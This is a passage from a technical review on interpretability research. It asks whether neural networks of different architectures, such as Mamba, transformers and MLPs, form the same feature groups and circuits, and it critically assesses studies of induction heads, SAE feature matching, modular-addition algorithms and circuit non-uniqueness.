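Many transformers do this with two attention heads. The first head copies information about "Ada" into the position of the next token, "Finch". When "Ada" appears again, the second head attends to the position that carries this information and copies "Finch" to the output.

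To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal on one route through the network with its value from an altered text, such as one with another surname, and measures the effect on the output. They tested 128 random examples per condition, with the two occurrences of the first token 8 to 128 tokens apart. The table shows their layer 17 results in terms of the "Ada Finch" example. The ranges cover the average drops at five distances.

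| Signal replaced in layer 17 | Drop in the score for "Finch" |
|---|---|
| State just before the second "Ada" | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Input to the state at the first "Ada" or at "Finch" | About 0 |
| Input to the state one token after "Finch" | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at "Finch" | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at the first "Ada" | 8.3 to 11.4 |

The convolution combines "Ada" and "Finch", and the result enters the state one token after "Finch". When "Ada" appears again, the model retrieves the surname from the state. Wang and colleagues call the delay "off by one" and found it again in an early look at the name-completion task. They do not know why it occurs, since Mamba could in principle store "Finch" immediately.

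They conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm. This seems right at a general level, because both link a token to the one before it, store the link and use it later, but the steps differ in detail. In the transformer, "Finch" stays at its own position until attention retrieves it. In Mamba, changing the input to the state at that position has no effect, because the important update comes one token later. Whether the sixth claim (that the groups carry out the same algorithm) holds therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

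There is better evidence that both networks contain groups with the same function. The parts do not match one to one, since two attention heads in different layers correspond to a convolution and a state that can work within a single layer. Layers other than 17 are also involved. Wang and colleagues mention a weaker effect in layer 20 and describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but at distances of 64 and 128 tokens, replacing the state in layer 12 lowered the score by about 2, more than replacing it in layer 20 did. Mamba may use a larger group of layers when the repetition is far away. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative and includes no measure of similarity.

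### What does 99.98 per cent measure?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much closer agreement. They compared a middle layer of Mamba-130M with a middle layer of Pythia-70M, using SAE features and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They found "no evidence of systematic representational divergence" and classed 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia.

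Nagaraj and colleagues compared features using Jaccard similarity, which is the share of tokens activating both features among those activating at least one. Any activation above zero counts equally. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they took the highest similarity with any of Pythia's 32,768 features. These scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and 12,285 were above 0.35, the threshold for calling a feature aligned.

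The aligned features therefore score near the top of the observed range but well below a perfect 1. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means that they coincide on 519 of them. The best pair in the study would coincide on 583. In Wang and colleagues' study, almost a third of the features had nearly perfect partners. The two studies use different measures, but features for single tokens should score highly on both, so the absence of such high-scoring features here needs an explanation.

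Whether a score of 0.35 indicates a strong match depends on how often the features are active. If two unrelated features were each active on a random 1 per cent of tokens, their expected similarity would be about 0.005, so 0.35 would be far above chance. If each were active on 55 per cent of tokens, chance alone would produce 0.38. A single Pythia feature that was active on every token would also match every Mamba feature, with a similarity equal to the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature was active. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active or how many Mamba features share the same partner. Nearly all the best scores fall between 0.35 and 0.41, and features that are active very often could produce this narrow range without any shared meaning.

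Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they took the thresholds from the data and have no scores for random pairs. They also note that Pythia's longer list of features gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match. They still conclude that architecture may have a negligible effect on core semantic understanding, but these scores are not enough to support that conclusion.

Nagaraj and colleagues also looked for differences among the three features below the threshold. One Mamba feature, with a similarity of 0.324 to its closest partner in Pythia, responded strongly to web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish text. The Pythia feature responded most strongly to line breaks after times in tables. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns, but Mamba's SAE also had fewer features, which could have the same effect.

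### What does 5 per cent measure?

The much lower figure comes from *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about improving Mamba by amplifying selected activations. In an appendix, they compare circuits in Mamba and a transformer, and report an activation similarity of 0.78, an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57 and a functional similarity of 0.23. They also report that only 5 per cent of features are transferable between the architectures.

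Where they give the 5 per cent figure, they do not explain what makes a feature transferable. It could mean that a feature has a similar effect when they insert it into the other model, or that it passes a similarity threshold. It is also unclear what the 5 per cent is a share of. Their SAE compresses 768 activations into only 230 features, and 5 per cent of those features would be about 12. An SAE with fewer features than activations cannot separate features in superposition in the usual way.

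The models also differ in more than their architecture. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, which uses a different tokenizer. They describe the GPT-2 model as trained on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas Mamba was trained on the Pile, which is much larger and more varied. The comparison includes no second copy of either model trained from another seed, so the effect of architecture cannot be separated from the effects of tokenizer, training data and seed. The closest thing to a baseline is their finding that Mamba models of different sizes preserve 78 per cent of features, but they may have measured preservation and transfer differently.

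Mohan and colleagues also report a comparison that involves groups directly. In both models, they ablated sets of activation dimensions associated with factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Three of the nine kinds of fact illustrate the results:

| Kind of fact | Transformer, before and after | Mamba, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 121.26 → 79.05 | 40.21 → 231.09 |
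| Continent | 66.07 → 36.49 | 35.22 → 51.46 |
| Country of origin | 138.64 → 168.64 | 125.77 → 286.78 |

Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 198 per cent on average. The paper's text gives 394.1 per cent, but that is the increase for only one kind, the original network of a television programme. The transformer's perplexity fell for seven of the nine. Mohan and colleagues infer that Mamba stores factual knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces.

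Another possible explanation is that Mamba is more easily disrupted by any ablation. In the paper's own measurements, Mamba's output is on average about four times as sensitive as GPT-2's to small changes in internal activations. Ablating random sets of dimensions might therefore also do much more damage in Mamba, but the comparison reports no random sets. GPT-2's results are also hard to interpret. If removing a set of dimensions usually improves predictions about a kind of fact, the model was probably not relying on that set to recall those facts. The experiment may have compared an important group in Mamba with an unimportant one in GPT-2.

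The paper's evidence that Mamba's parts work together is mixed as well. Mohan and colleagues scored several circuits on whether a behaviour requires them (necessity) and whether they are enough to produce it (sufficiency). The best set scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and they concluded from this that circuits cooperate. But circuits whose effects simply add up would also be insufficient alone. In a separate analysis of Mamba's parameters, they found almost no interaction between five functional modules and concluded that the modules' contributions combine linearly.

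### Do the three results conflict?

The headline numbers of 0.74, 99.98 per cent and 5 per cent look incompatible, but they are not measurements of the same quantity.

| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 for both models | 32,768 for Pythia, 12,288 for Mamba | 230 |
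| Layers | All | One from each model | Not given with the 5 per cent figure |
| Headline number | Average best correlation between activations | Share of features with a best token overlap above 0.35 | Share of "transferable" features |
| Comparison with another seed | Yes | No | No |

A percentage of matching features means little without its threshold. In Wang and colleagues' data on two models, just over 30 per cent of Pythia's features would match at a threshold of 0.95, while most features that have a clear meaning would match at 0.2.

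The low figure could also be correct even if most features are active on the same tokens. Suppose both models have a feature for French text, but one uses it to choose the next word and the other hardly uses it. The features' activations would correlate strongly, but inserting one model's feature into the other might do nothing. Mohan and colleagues' other scores fit this pattern, with 0.78 for activations and 0.23 for function. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that similarity fell once the models' decisions had formed, which is also consistent with this explanation.

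The results do not contradict one another, but they are not equally reliable. Wang and colleagues' 0.74 is the most informative, because their study includes baselines and models trained on the same data. The 99.98 per cent cannot count as evidence of agreement without a comparison with random pairs, nor can the 5 per cent count as evidence against it until that figure is defined.

### From single features to groups

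None of the three headline numbers measures how well groups match. Matching single features can underestimate that, as in the photograph example. Suppose Pythia has one feature for all days of the week and Mamba has seven, one for each day. If the seven days are equally common and all are rare in the text, each Mamba feature has a correlation of only about 0.38 with Pythia's, but the sum of the seven could match it perfectly. This might explain some of the moderate correlations that Wang and colleagues found for complex features.

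With 24,576 features to choose from, a program could combine enough of them to imitate almost any signal on a small sample of text. A test of group matching therefore has to limit the size of the groups, check the match on new text, and compare the match with those from random groups of the same size.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing groups. They paired features from two language models by the correlation of their activations, then tested whether features with similar directions in one model have partners with similar directions in the other. Their measures allow for rotation, and they applied them both to whole sets of features and to semantic categories such as emotions. The geometric arrangements of the paired features were more similar than those of randomly paired features.

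This is evidence of agreement on what Trott calls the configurational axis, the shape of the arrangement within activation space. But the models were all transformers, so the result does not show whether the arrangement depends on attention. The researchers also chose the categories. Features for joy and anger can have a similar arrangement in two models without forming a unit with a particular function in either.

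Researchers have also begun to train crosscoders on models with different architectures. Both models then share one list of features, and each feature has a separate direction in each model. Researchers don't have to match two lists afterwards, so this removes the variation between separately trained SAEs. However, the list has a limited length, so the crosscoder may save space by merging two features that only partly coincide. It also produces a list of single features, not groups. To test whether groups match, researchers would have to group the shared features twice, once with each model's own activations and ablations, and count how often two features that are grouped together in one model are also grouped together in the other.

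## Do different architectures trained on the same small task form the same groups?

Nobody knows in advance which groups a language model should contain, so comparing two models can only show whether they agree. Small mathematical tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out the possible solutions on paper and check what each group of neurons computes. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. For example, if p is 12, the inputs 10 and 3 give 1.

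### How a group of neurons adds two numbers

Trained networks usually place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on one or more circles. On a circle of frequency f, each number lies f/p of a turn beyond the one before it. If p is 59 and f is 17, for example, 7 sits right next to 0, because seven steps make 119/59 of a turn, just over two full turns. The neurons fall into groups that each work with one frequency. Within a group, the neurons differ in their phase, the number s at which they peak:

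activation = ReLU( cos(2πf(a − s)/p) + cos(2πf(b − s)/p) )

contribution to the score for answer c = activation × cos(2πf(c − 2s)/p)

Take p = 5, f = 1 and five neurons with phases 0 to 4. For the sum 1 + 2, they behave as follows:

| Neuron | Part from a = 1 | Part from b = 2 | Activation | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 | 4 |
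| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 3 |

Only neurons 1 and 2 contribute to the scores:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From neuron 1 | −1.06 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.40 | −1.06 |
| From neuron 2 | 0.40 | −1.06 | −1.06 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Total | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Neuron 1 alone would give the answer 2, and neuron 2 alone would give 4. Together they give the correct answer, 3, even though the one neuron that favours 3 is inactive. The group gets all 25 possible sums right, while neuron 1 alone gets only three. This is a clear case of a group doing what its members cannot do alone, but the neurons' contributions to each score add up, so the pairwise interaction that the coalition study calls synergy is zero for every pair of them.

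One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer among five numbers, but not among many. With p = 59 and one frequency, the answers next to the right one on the circle get 99.4 per cent of the right answer's score. With three equally strong groups, at frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets only 65 per cent when a and b are equal. Trained networks usually have several such groups.

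### Group composition

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs and transformers on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A group in the mathematical sense is a set of operations that one can carry out in succession, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

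They proposed one algorithm for all these tasks. The network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer a score that is highest when the answer's matrix equals the product. A rule that assigns suitable matrices is called a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation.

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one MLP trained on the reorderings of five items. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 served one representation, 7 served another and 2 were always off. Deleting the matrix product that the larger set computes raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Deleting the smaller set's product raised it only to 0.0009.

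They then tested both architectures on seven mathematical groups, with four seeds each. In every case, a few representations accounted on average for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the embeddings and output weights. But networks with the same architecture and different seeds learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours "weak universality", meaning shared principles, over "strong universality", meaning the same features and circuits in every network. If so, claim 6 (the same algorithm) can hold while claim 5 (one-to-one matching) fails, even between networks that differ only in their seed.

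The evidence that the architectures share an algorithm is weaker for modular addition than for reorderings. When the researchers kept only the parts of the hidden layer that the algorithm needs, the loss on reorderings of five items fell in both architectures. In the transformers trained on modular addition, the loss rose from 0.0000003 to 0.02 for p = 113 and from 0.0000002 to 0.26 for p = 118. Something outside the proposed algorithm evidently helped these transformers.

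### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that even modular addition can be solved in more than one way. They trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, which makes the model much like an MLP.

The "clock" solution adds the angles of a and b. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and attention can provide it. The "pizza" solution instead averages the two points on the circle, then works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce. Its weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. With p = 12, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although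 the two sums differ. The solutions produce different scores for answer c:

clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

The five neurons in the example above match the pizza formula exactly. Their score for the right answer is 1 when a and b are equal, 0.81 when they are one step apart and 0.31 when they are two steps apart.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the solutions apart:

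| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity (how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (how little the right answer's score depends on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

For single circles of Model A, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Gradient symmetricity partly reflects a network's design, because a network that starts by adding the two embeddings must respond identically to both, whatever it learns. Distance irrelevance doesn't have this problem, and Zhong and colleagues treat a low value of it as the decisive sign of a pizza.

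The frequency groups also depended on one another. Model A's accuracy on the sums was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. In an MLP with two hidden layers, the researchers traced one pizza to 44 neurons and found that nearly every neuron contributed to only one pizza. The hedonic-game method assumes this kind of division into non-overlapping groups.

Attention made the clock possible but did not guarantee it. When Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. After several tries, they also got a pizza from a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention. One-layer MLPs gave very different results depending on whether they added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. With the embeddings side by side, the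 MLPs' scores generally depended little on a − b.

### Does one abstract algorithm cover them all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences disappear at a more abstract level of description. They trained MLPs and both transformer designs, with one to four layers. In the first layer, they found mostly "simple neurons", which add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* of the same frequency. The five neurons above are simple neurons, though in general a simple neuron can have a different phase for each input.

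To test this description, they replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves and checked whether the network still got every sum right. They trained ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and counted a combination as a failure if any seed lost accuracy. The replacement worked over a wide range of settings. The architectures still differed in their deeper layers, where waves in a and b were enough to describe the MLPs, but describing the transformers also required waves in a + b.

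The proposed algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that have no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each frequency group narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle. With p = 59 and f = 17, one such set is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. Only the right answer is near the centre of the set for every frequency.

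McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. A network with slightly more than ln p randomly chosen frequencies (five for p = 59) has about an even chance of scoring every wrong answer at least 15 per cent below the right one. Their derivation relies on rough approximations, but in their experiments the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in MLPs and both kinds of transformer, for p up to several thousand.

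The number of groups also depends on depth and on whether the network has learned embeddings. One-layer MLPs without learned embeddings form a group for every possible frequency, or 29 groups for p = 59. MLPs with learned embeddings or more layers form far fewer. A study that compared a transformer only with a one-layer MLP without learned embeddings could easily attribute this difference to attention by mistake.

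Part of the variation between seeds is also superficial. When p is prime, renumbering the inputs and outputs can turn any frequency into any other, so a network with frequency 17 and one with frequency 3 may differ only in labelling. McCracken and colleagues use such a renumbering to compare neurons with different frequencies. Renumbering doesn't remove all the differences that Chughtai and colleagues found, because the representations for reorderings have matrices of different sizes.

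The abstract algorithm rules out little. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response is a wave fits their definition of an approximate set, and that clocks and pizzas can both carry out the algorithm. The theorem can't split up addition when p is prime, so in that case it is only an analogy. Better evidence comes from 5,000 models with p = 66, in which all the architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues also suggest that the algorithm extends to reorderings. Stander and colleagues had found that circuits for reorderings use exact sets of this kind instead of the matrix products that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. McCracken and colleagues did not test any mathematical groups between the two extremes of addition and reorderings.

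### Does the clock occur in practice?

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that trained networks do not use the clock. They treat all neurons with the same frequency as a single unit and examine the shape their inputs form across all pairs of numbers. They prove that simple neurons with the same phase for a and b produce a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions here.

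They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within a frequency group, so both representations were discs. An MLP that adds its embeddings also produced a disc, while an MLP that concatenates them produced a torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded where each neuron was most active. The table gives the distance between the resulting distributions, which is 0 if they are identical.

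| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fixed and ordinary attention | 0.03 |
| MLP with added embeddings and either transformer | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| MLP with embeddings side by side and any other design | 0.17 to 0.29 |

By this measure, the two MLPs differ more than any other pair, and removing ordinary attention from a transformer makes hardly any difference. The shape of a network's groups seems to depend more on whether it adds its inputs or keeps them separate than on whether it has attention.

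The argument against the clock is weaker than this. Its proof assumes simple neurons, which already rules out a clock because a clock needs products of waves before the hidden layer. The argument therefore depends on how well simple neurons describe real transformers, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also have a wave in a + b. They conclude that the two transformers are very close "under all metrics", but the distance between them on gradient symmetricity is 0.77, which they label a very strong difference in their table. In the same appendix, they describe both transformers as far from an MLP that adds its embeddings, while in the main text they call all three nearly the same.

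The two teams analysed the same trained clock network. Zhong and colleagues found that its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that its neurons were most active when a and b were close. Both can be right, because the first result is about the network's answers and the second is about what happens inside a group of neurons. The teams disagree partly about which of these should define an algorithm.

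Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still see a universal principle, because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc. But flattening loses information. For p = 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are at different points on the torus but land on the same point on the disc. Networks that share a principle in this sense can therefore have different weaknesses.

### Circles in later work

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout of embeddings and output weights as robust across studies of modular addition. Yet only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circles, and about 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones did. McCracken and colleagues attribute the non-circular shapes to plotting a component from one frequency against a component from another. Two components from the same frequency group form a circle.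 This explanation may not account for every failure, because the test requires each component to be close to a pure wave but does not require two components to share a frequency.

Two other recent papers compare how the architectures learn. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) tracks loops in networks' internal representations during grokking, the delayed jump from memorising training examples to solving new ones. In transformers with p = 113 and 149, the expected change appeared at every training share used. In an MLP with p = 113, one measure of loops in the embeddings rose clearly with larger training shares but only modestly with the smallest. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that, on modular multiplication, an MLP with its embeddings side by side performed as well as a transformer and generalised sooner. Equal performance does not show that the two formed the same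 groups, as Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks illustrate.

### Bilinear MLPs

The four main studies in this dispute all used plain MLPs, while LLaMA and the digit classifier in the coalition study have gated ones. The difference could matter here, because a gate multiplies and the clock needs multiplication. The simplest gated block is the bilinear MLP, which leaves out the SiLU. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes its hidden layer as:

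g(x) = (W · x) ⊙ (V · x)

If such a layer receives the sines and cosines of two angles x and y, one neuron can compute cos x · cos y and another sin x · sin y. Their difference is cos(x + y). Two more neurons give sin(x + y), so four neurons can carry out the clock algorithm for one frequency without attention. Training might still lead to another solution.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that one can read the interactions in such a layer directly from its weights. Every output is a sum of products of two inputs:

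output = sum over all j and k of B_jk · x_j · x_k

If ablation sets inputs to zero, the interaction between inputs j and k is (B_jk + B_kj) · x_j · x_k, whatever other inputs are present. There are no three-way interactions, so PAS and the Shapley interaction index always agree for these inputs.

This also makes it possible to compare two layers exactly, even if their neurons don't match. Suppose one network computes x₁ · x₂ with a single neuron. Another has two neurons, which compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and it outputs a quarter of their difference, which is also x₁ · x₂. The neurons differ, but both layers have the same B once j and k are treated alike. Pearce and colleagues also break B down into a weighted sum of squares, each depending on one direction in the input. They found that a few such directions captured interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classification and language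 modelling.

This comparison requires both networks to take the same inputs. Networks trained on modular addition do so once a researcher multiplies their embeddings into W and V. Two language models have different residual streams, which a researcher would first have to align. The exact method also fails for blocks with a SiLU, such as LLaMA's, because the strength of each product then depends on the gate's input.

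### Agreement at one level, disagreement at another

Whether networks trained on modular addition agree depends on how one describes them.

| Description | Do different seeds agree? | Do different architectures agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies have a group | No | No |
| How the number of groups grows with p | Broadly | Yes with learned embeddings; one-layer MLPs without them differ |
| Shape of a group's inputs | Mostly | Depends on how the inputs are combined |
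| How far the answer scores depend on a − b | Mostly, for a given design and width | Disputed |
| Each first-layer neuron has one main frequency, and groups add their scores | Yes | Yes |

A claim that groups "are the same" in two architectures is therefore incomplete without the level of description at which they match. The most general description in the table gives the least information about how a particular network works.

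This agreement may not extend to language models. Modular addition has so much symmetry that waves are a natural solution for almost any network. Researchers also know to look for waves, so they can group neurons with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. No comparable tool can list the features a language model should have. Mistral and Llama do have a similar structure, the circles of weekdays, but weekday arithmetic is itself modular addition with p = 7.

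The small networks also have more neurons than they need. McCracken and colleagues trained one-layer networks with between 512 and 16,384 neurons for p = 59. As width increased, neurons less often mixed a second frequency with their main one, so the groups became cleaner. Language models have more features than neurons, so even if they solve a task with similar groups, those groups may overlap too much for a method that assigns each neuron to just one.

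## Which choices in a study make a claim of generality strong or weak?

There is no known correct way to group a language model's neurons or features that researchers can check their results against. The strength of a claim about these groups therefore depends on how often the researchers repeated the analysis, what they compared it with, and how freely they could search for a match.

### Would a second run find the same units?

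In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

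The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

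The problem could be worse for groups of features. If each feature independently had a 42 per cent chance of reappearing, both members of a pair would reappear 18 per cent of the time, and all five members of a larger group 1.3 per cent of the time. But assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that broad semantic clusters may stay more consistent than single features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that features which rarely reappear can still belong to subspaces that do. The rotated units for warmth and brightness in the photograph example showed this pattern. A group can therefore be more repeatable than its members, but showing this requires comparing groups from repeated runs, and Chowdhury and colleagues report no such comparison.

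According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that SAEs trained from two seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their features in GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and enforced sparsity differently. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with a penalty on total activation agree more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Agreement also fell as the number of features in the SAE grew, and rose with longer training. Researchers who compare two architectures using SAEs of different sizes, as Nagaraj and colleagues did, may therefore mistake an effect of SAE size for an effect of architecture.

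Sharing a seed can also make SAEs' features more alike. Another team matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that every SAE in it started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depend on this.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that researchers who match feature directions between runs also report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output when ablated. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve physics equations, found an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds, but its measure of how causal effects are localised was stable across seeds of the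 networks themselves. A finding about causal effects can therefore hold across seeds even if the SAEs learn different features.

### What does the method find in an untrained network?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any group found there must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted the feature's activity on other text.

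In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. A random transformer seems to score above chance because it still receives a consistent vector for each token and passes much of it on. Its features responded to single words such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had more abstract features, such as one for phrases about economic development.

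Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, while features in the random models did not become more complex in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture learned computation in trained models, but that a high average score does not prove it. Many of the single-token matches between Pythia and Mamba might also appear without any training.

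Each architecture needs its own control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), for example, looked for interpretable features in the raw coordinates of three language models and repeated the search with random weights.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |

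Mistral has the highest score both before and after training. The paper attributes the high score before training to Mistral's smaller vocabulary. Qwen improves the most over random weights, so comparing only the trained models would have wrongly ranked Mistral first.

Controls can also replace the analysis tool instead of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes SAEs that were partly kept at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Intervention was a more demanding test than interpretability. When researchers used features to control the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

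*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how much supervised fine-tuning changed the relations between a model's features, and compared this change with the differences between runs that varied only in their seed. The change was about 16 standard deviations from the seed-to-seed average. As a control, the study replaced the trained SAE's features with random directions, and the result was almost identical (−16.4 instead of −15.9). Detecting the change therefore did not require learned features.

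A similarity score is also hard to interpret without reference points for strong and weak resemblance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used CKA, a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations, on image classifiers. A network scored 0.90 to 0.94 with a copy that computed exactly the same function through different activations, and 0.01 to 0.06 with an untrained network. Pairs with different architectures scored 0.36 to 0.54.

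### One network, many explanations

Even a perfect explanation of a network may have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce this result, including:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

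In a network small enough to test every possible circuit, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving roughly 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be. They found 159 places that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

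The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median found by the circuit-first approach rose from 38 with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 with hidden layers of five. The number fell as the network learned more tasks, up to about four, presumably because the tasks competed for the same neurons. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so these results do not predict how many explanations a language model allows.

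When more than one explanation fits a network, researchers can wrongly conclude either that two networks differ or that they match. Suppose both XOR formulas fit both of two networks. A researcher who reports a different formula for each network will conclude that they use different algorithms, while one who searches for a formula that fits both will conclude that they use the same algorithm. Researchers can reduce this freedom to choose by fixing the search procedure in advance and reporting all the explanations that pass, not just the best one.

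*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar non-uniqueness in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem is not limited to toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Yavuz found alternatives to the capital-city neurons more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. A comparison of two architectures should therefore use questions that both models answer with similar confidence.

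Researchers disagree about whether the differences between alternative circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs and found that structurally different circuits had the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis method and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. These results could both be right, since the studies varied different things.

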